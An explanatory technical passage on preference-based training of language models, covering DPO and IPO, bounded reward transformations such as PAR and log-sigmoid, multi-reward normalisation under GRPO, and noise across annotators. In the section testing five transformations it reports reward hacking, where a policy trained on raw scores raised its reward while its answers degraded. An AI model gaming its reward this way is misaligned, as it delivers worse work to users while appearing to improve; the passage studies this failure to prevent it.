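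If every annotator prefers the same answer, the reward gap is infinite. Azar and colleagues point out that the other answer then gets a probability of zero however large λ is, so the penalty has no effect. Unanimity can easily occur by chance. If the true preference is 80%, three independent judgements all favour the better answer about half the time. With only one judgement per pair, every pair is unanimous.

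A separate reward model offers some protection, because it has to score thousands of answers with shared parameters and usually can't make every reward gap infinite. Developers also regularise the reward model. Azar and colleagues argue that the resulting underfitting keeps the final policy close to the reference model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, removes that protection. It uses the two-answer formula above to replace the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model with λh, where h is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer above their reference value. It then fits the policy directly to the comparisons by minimising −ln σ(λh). For a pair with one judgement, this loss keeps falling towards zero as h grows, and λ affects only how quickly it falls.

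### A bounded alternative

Azar and colleagues propose replacing the score with the probability that annotators prefer an answer to a randomly drawn comparison answer. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so the policy's odds between two answers are at most exp(1/λ) times the reference odds. They call the method identity preference optimisation (IPO) because it uses the preference probability itself rather than its log-odds.

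If two answers are equally likely, both under the reference model and as comparison answers, and annotators always prefer the first, then the first has a win rate of 3/4 and the second 1/4. The first answer's rate is below 1 because half its comparisons are with itself, and each of these ties counts as half a win. The win rates differ by 0.5, so the policy gives the first answer a probability of σ(0.5/λ).

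| Annotators who prefer the first answer | Score gap | Policy from scores, λ = 1 | Policy from scores, λ = 10 | IPO, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.800 | 0.535 | 0.574 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.613 | 0.620 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.666 | 0.622 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 | 1 | 0.622 |

The same λ is a much stronger penalty under IPO because IPO's reward has a smaller range. With λ = 0.1, IPO would give the first answer in the last row a probability of 0.993.

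In practice, IPO doesn't need to estimate the preference probabilities. For each comparison it minimises (h − 1/(2λ))², so the target for h is finite. Azar and colleagues tested this with three answers, using one judgement per pair, and the judgements formed a consistent ranking. They ran each setting ten times, for 18,000 steps each time. DPO ended up always choosing the top answer at every λ they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when λ was large. These results match the algebra, but Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to later work.

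Later papers found three weaknesses in IPO:

- A fixed target may be too small to correct the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can reach zero loss on a pair while the worse answer remains more likely. With λ = 0.1 the target is 5, so this happens if the reference model favours the worse answer by more than 148 to 1. Such odds are common for long answers, whose probabilities are products over many words.
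- *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss controls only the ratio between two answers' probabilities. If both fall to a hundredth of their reference values, the loss doesn't change. DPO has the same weakness.
- The reward depends on the comparison answers. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for IPO's optimum that shows the separate effects of the reference model and the way developers sample comparisons.

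The choice of comparison answers can have a large effect. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 99% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model holds. If all three are equally common as comparison answers, A's win rate is 0.20 higher than B's, and IPO with λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of A over B by 7.6. If 90% of the comparison answers are C, A and B both win nearly always, so their win rates differ by only 0.04 and the factor falls to 1.4. The Bradley–Terry score gap between A and B is 1.4 in both cases.

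*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses IPO because DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can overwhelm the penalty. However, Fu and colleagues found DPO effective on a standard set of conversations, so an infinite optimum needn't harm a model if training stops well before reaching it.

### Transforming the scores

Developers can also keep the reward model and transform its scores before the second stage of training. The table shows what each transformation preserves. "Centring" means subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt, such as the score of a reference answer.

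| Transformation | Ranking of answers to a prompt | Best policy at the same λ | Balance between several rewards in a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Dividing by one standard deviation | Kept | Changed, unless λ is divided by it too | Kept only if all rewards have the same divisor |
| Clipping | Ties beyond the limits | Changed | Changed |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | Kept | Changed | Changed |
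| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | Kept | Changed | Changed |

Dividing rewards by a different standard deviation for each prompt gives each prompt its own effective λ. Using a running standard deviation also changes the effective λ as training proceeds.

The next table shows how much the transformations weaken the reward at different levels. Each entry is the factor by which the policy multiplies the reference odds of the better answer when the two answers' centred scores differ by 4 and λ = 1.

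| Transformation | −6 to −2 | −2 to 2 | 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| Divide by 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Clip at −3 and 3 | 2.7 | 54.6 | 2.7 |
| Sigmoid | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Log-sigmoid | 48.2 | 7.4 | 1.1 |

The sigmoid, σ, has both an upper and a lower bound, so it gives a bad answer and a terrible one nearly the same value. The log-sigmoid, ln σ, has only an upper bound, and when a bad answer improves, the transformed reward rises by almost as much as the original reward.

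Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid using reasoning similar to control as inference. They call an answer "good" if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference answer, which has probability σ(r − r_ref). Conditioning the reference model on a good answer multiplies each answer's probability by σ(r − r_ref). The penalised policy with λ = 1 does the same if the reward is ln σ(r − r_ref). Adding a constant to the reward changes the logistic likelihood discussed earlier, but here the constant cancels because it is added to both r and r_ref.

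They tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. They trained it at many values of λ and compared models that had moved equally far from the reference. Models trained on the transformed reward won more comparisons at every distance and relied less on shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists. Centring alone made no difference, as expected from the algebra. Applying the log-sigmoid without centring made results worse, because the arbitrary prompt constants then determine where each reward levels off.

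### A test of five transformations

Fu and colleagues compared reward transformations by training Gemma2-2B with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for one pass through the prompts. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), applies a sigmoid to the difference between an answer's score and a reference answer's score, then averages the result over ten reference answers. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the results. The win rates below compare each trained model with the model before reinforcement learning, on a benchmark that adjusts for answer length. MT-Bench is a separate test of conversation.

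| Reward | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation from the running mean | 0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Rescaled to run from the lowest to the highest score so far | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
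| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

When trained on the raw score, the model earned higher and higher scores while its answers got worse, a failure known as reward hacking. Clipping didn't prevent this, probably because the upper limit rose with the running mean as the model's scores increased.

Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward should be bounded, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. However, rescaling scores to the observed range, which at any moment only shifts and divides them, did nearly as well as the sigmoid. If the scores so far span 20 units, dividing by 20 makes λ = 0.005 act like λ = 0.1 on the raw scores. The sigmoid also divides small gaps between scores by at least 4, since its slope never exceeds one quarter. In a separate test without transformation, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced reward hacking. Some of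 PAR's advantage may therefore come from a weaker reward rather than the shape of the curve. Comparing the methods at their best values of λ, or at equal distances from the reference model as Wang and colleagues did, would separate the effects of reward strength and curve shape.

A second set of experiments used about 43,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and four base models, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. PPO training on the raw score eventually led to reward hacking in Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B. Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps. PAR prevented these failures. Qwen3-4B improved steadily with either reward. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is to give developers more time to stop training before quality falls.

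PAR also made less difference under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the training signal for each is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to GRPO's lack of a critic. A critic is a network that predicts future reward, and large rewards can destabilise it. Another possible reason is that dividing by the standard deviation already removes the scale of the reward.

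### Adding several rewards

Developers often want answers that are both helpful and harmless, and add the two scores. Wang and colleagues give an example in which one answer beats the reference answer 90% of the time on each count, while another does so 45% of the time on one count and 99% on the other. The raw scores, which are log-odds, add up to 4.4 for both answers. The sum of log-sigmoids is the logarithm of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45 for the second, so at λ = 1 the policy favours the first by a factor of 1.8. If the two judgements are independent for a given answer, these products are the probabilities that it is good on both counts.

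A plain sum of rewards also depends on the units of each reward. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that when several rewards are divided by the same value, the reward with the largest scale dominates. The scales of learned rewards partly reflect how noisy the annotators were on each question, and that noise is a poor reason to weight one reward more than another.

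*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with applying GRPO to a sum of rewards. If the model writes two answers, totals of 0 and 1 give the same signals as totals of 0 and 2, because standardising two different numbers always gives −0.707 and 0.707. Liu and colleagues instead standardise each reward separately within the group, add the results and standardise again over the whole batch. Before that last step, an answer that wins on both rewards gets 1.414 instead of 0.707.

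They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, their method reached higher values of both rewards than GRPO. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO produced similar correctness, but the model failed to learn the format, which contributed less to the sum. On AIME, a mathematics competition, they report accuracy up to 6.3% higher than GRPO's for one model and 2.3% for another. *Two is better than one* (2026) also found that accuracy stayed at its peak with separate standardisation but gradually declined when the sum was standardised. Both methods used the same prompts, seeds and overall signal size.

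Standardising rewards separately can override the balance a developer intended. *BalCapRL* (2026) shows that answers with equal total rewards can receive different signals, and describes this difference as useful information about trade-offs.

| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Total | Signal from the total | Signal from separate standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.87 | −0.33 |
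| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.87 | −0.33 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.87 | −0.33 |

The most accurate answer gets the same signal as the two worst. Format varies little in this group, so its standard deviation is small and a single format failure counts heavily. The plain total is better if the developer chose the units of accuracy and format deliberately. If the units are arbitrary, standardising accuracy and format separately at least stops the units from determining the result, although the weights then change from group to group.

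Liu and colleagues also found that changing the weights often fails when one reward is much easier to earn than another. They recommend giving the easier reward only when the answer reaches a threshold on the harder one.

### Pooling annotators

A Bradley–Terry reward model normally treats all judgements as if they came from one person with β = 1. Suppose half the judgements come from careful annotators with β = 1.8 and half from careless ones with β = 0.2. They all agree on how good the answers are, and their average β is 1.

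| True reward gap | Careful annotators | Careless annotators | Pooled | Gap implied by pooled choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.525 | 0.618 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.550 | 0.704 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.973 | 0.599 | 0.786 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.690 | 0.845 | 1.69 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.916 | 2.39 |

Small gaps come out nearly right, but large ones shrink, because careless annotators still make mistakes on gaps large enough that careful ones don't. No single β can correct this. If answers A, B and C are evenly spaced, with neighbours 2 apart, the pooled choices imply gaps of 1.30 from A to B and from B to C, but 1.69 from A to C. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting reward puts neighbours 1.05 apart. It predicts 74% agreement between neighbours instead of the true 79%, and 89% between A and C instead of the true 84%.

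The reward model can rank answers wrongly if different annotators judge different pairs. Suppose B is better than A by 1 and C is better than A by 2. If only careful annotators compare B with A, the fitted gap between B and A is 1.8. If only careless annotators compare C with A, the fitted gap between C and A is 0.4, so the model scores B above C. Assigning pairs to annotators at random avoids this error, but large gaps still shrink. If annotators are noisier on one topic, all the score gaps on that topic also shrink, so the policy changes less there at the same λ.

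Annotators may also want different things. Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as an average over people, which makes disagreement look the same as noise. If 70% of annotators always prefer short answers and 30% always prefer long ones, the score gap is 0.85, the same as if every annotator chose the short answer 70% of the time. If the reference model writes both kinds equally often, the policy writes short answers 70% of the time at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1 it writes them more than 99.9% of the time, so the minority almost never gets the answers it prefers.

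An agreement rate doesn't distinguish noise from differences in taste. In Fu and colleagues' paper, two authors judged the same 200 pairs and agreed on 78%. If there were no ties, every pair was equally hard, and both authors had the same taste and β, each would have picked the better answer 87% of the time, which implies a score gap of 1.9. Differences in taste could produce the same agreement rate with much less noise.

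Showing annotators some pairs twice helps to separate noise from differences in taste, provided they don't remember their first choice. Noisy annotators sometimes change their answers, while those with firm but different tastes disagree only with each other. If the dataset records who made each judgement, and annotators differ mainly in how noisy they are, the developer can fit one shared reward and a separate β for each annotator, setting the average β to 1 to fix the scale.
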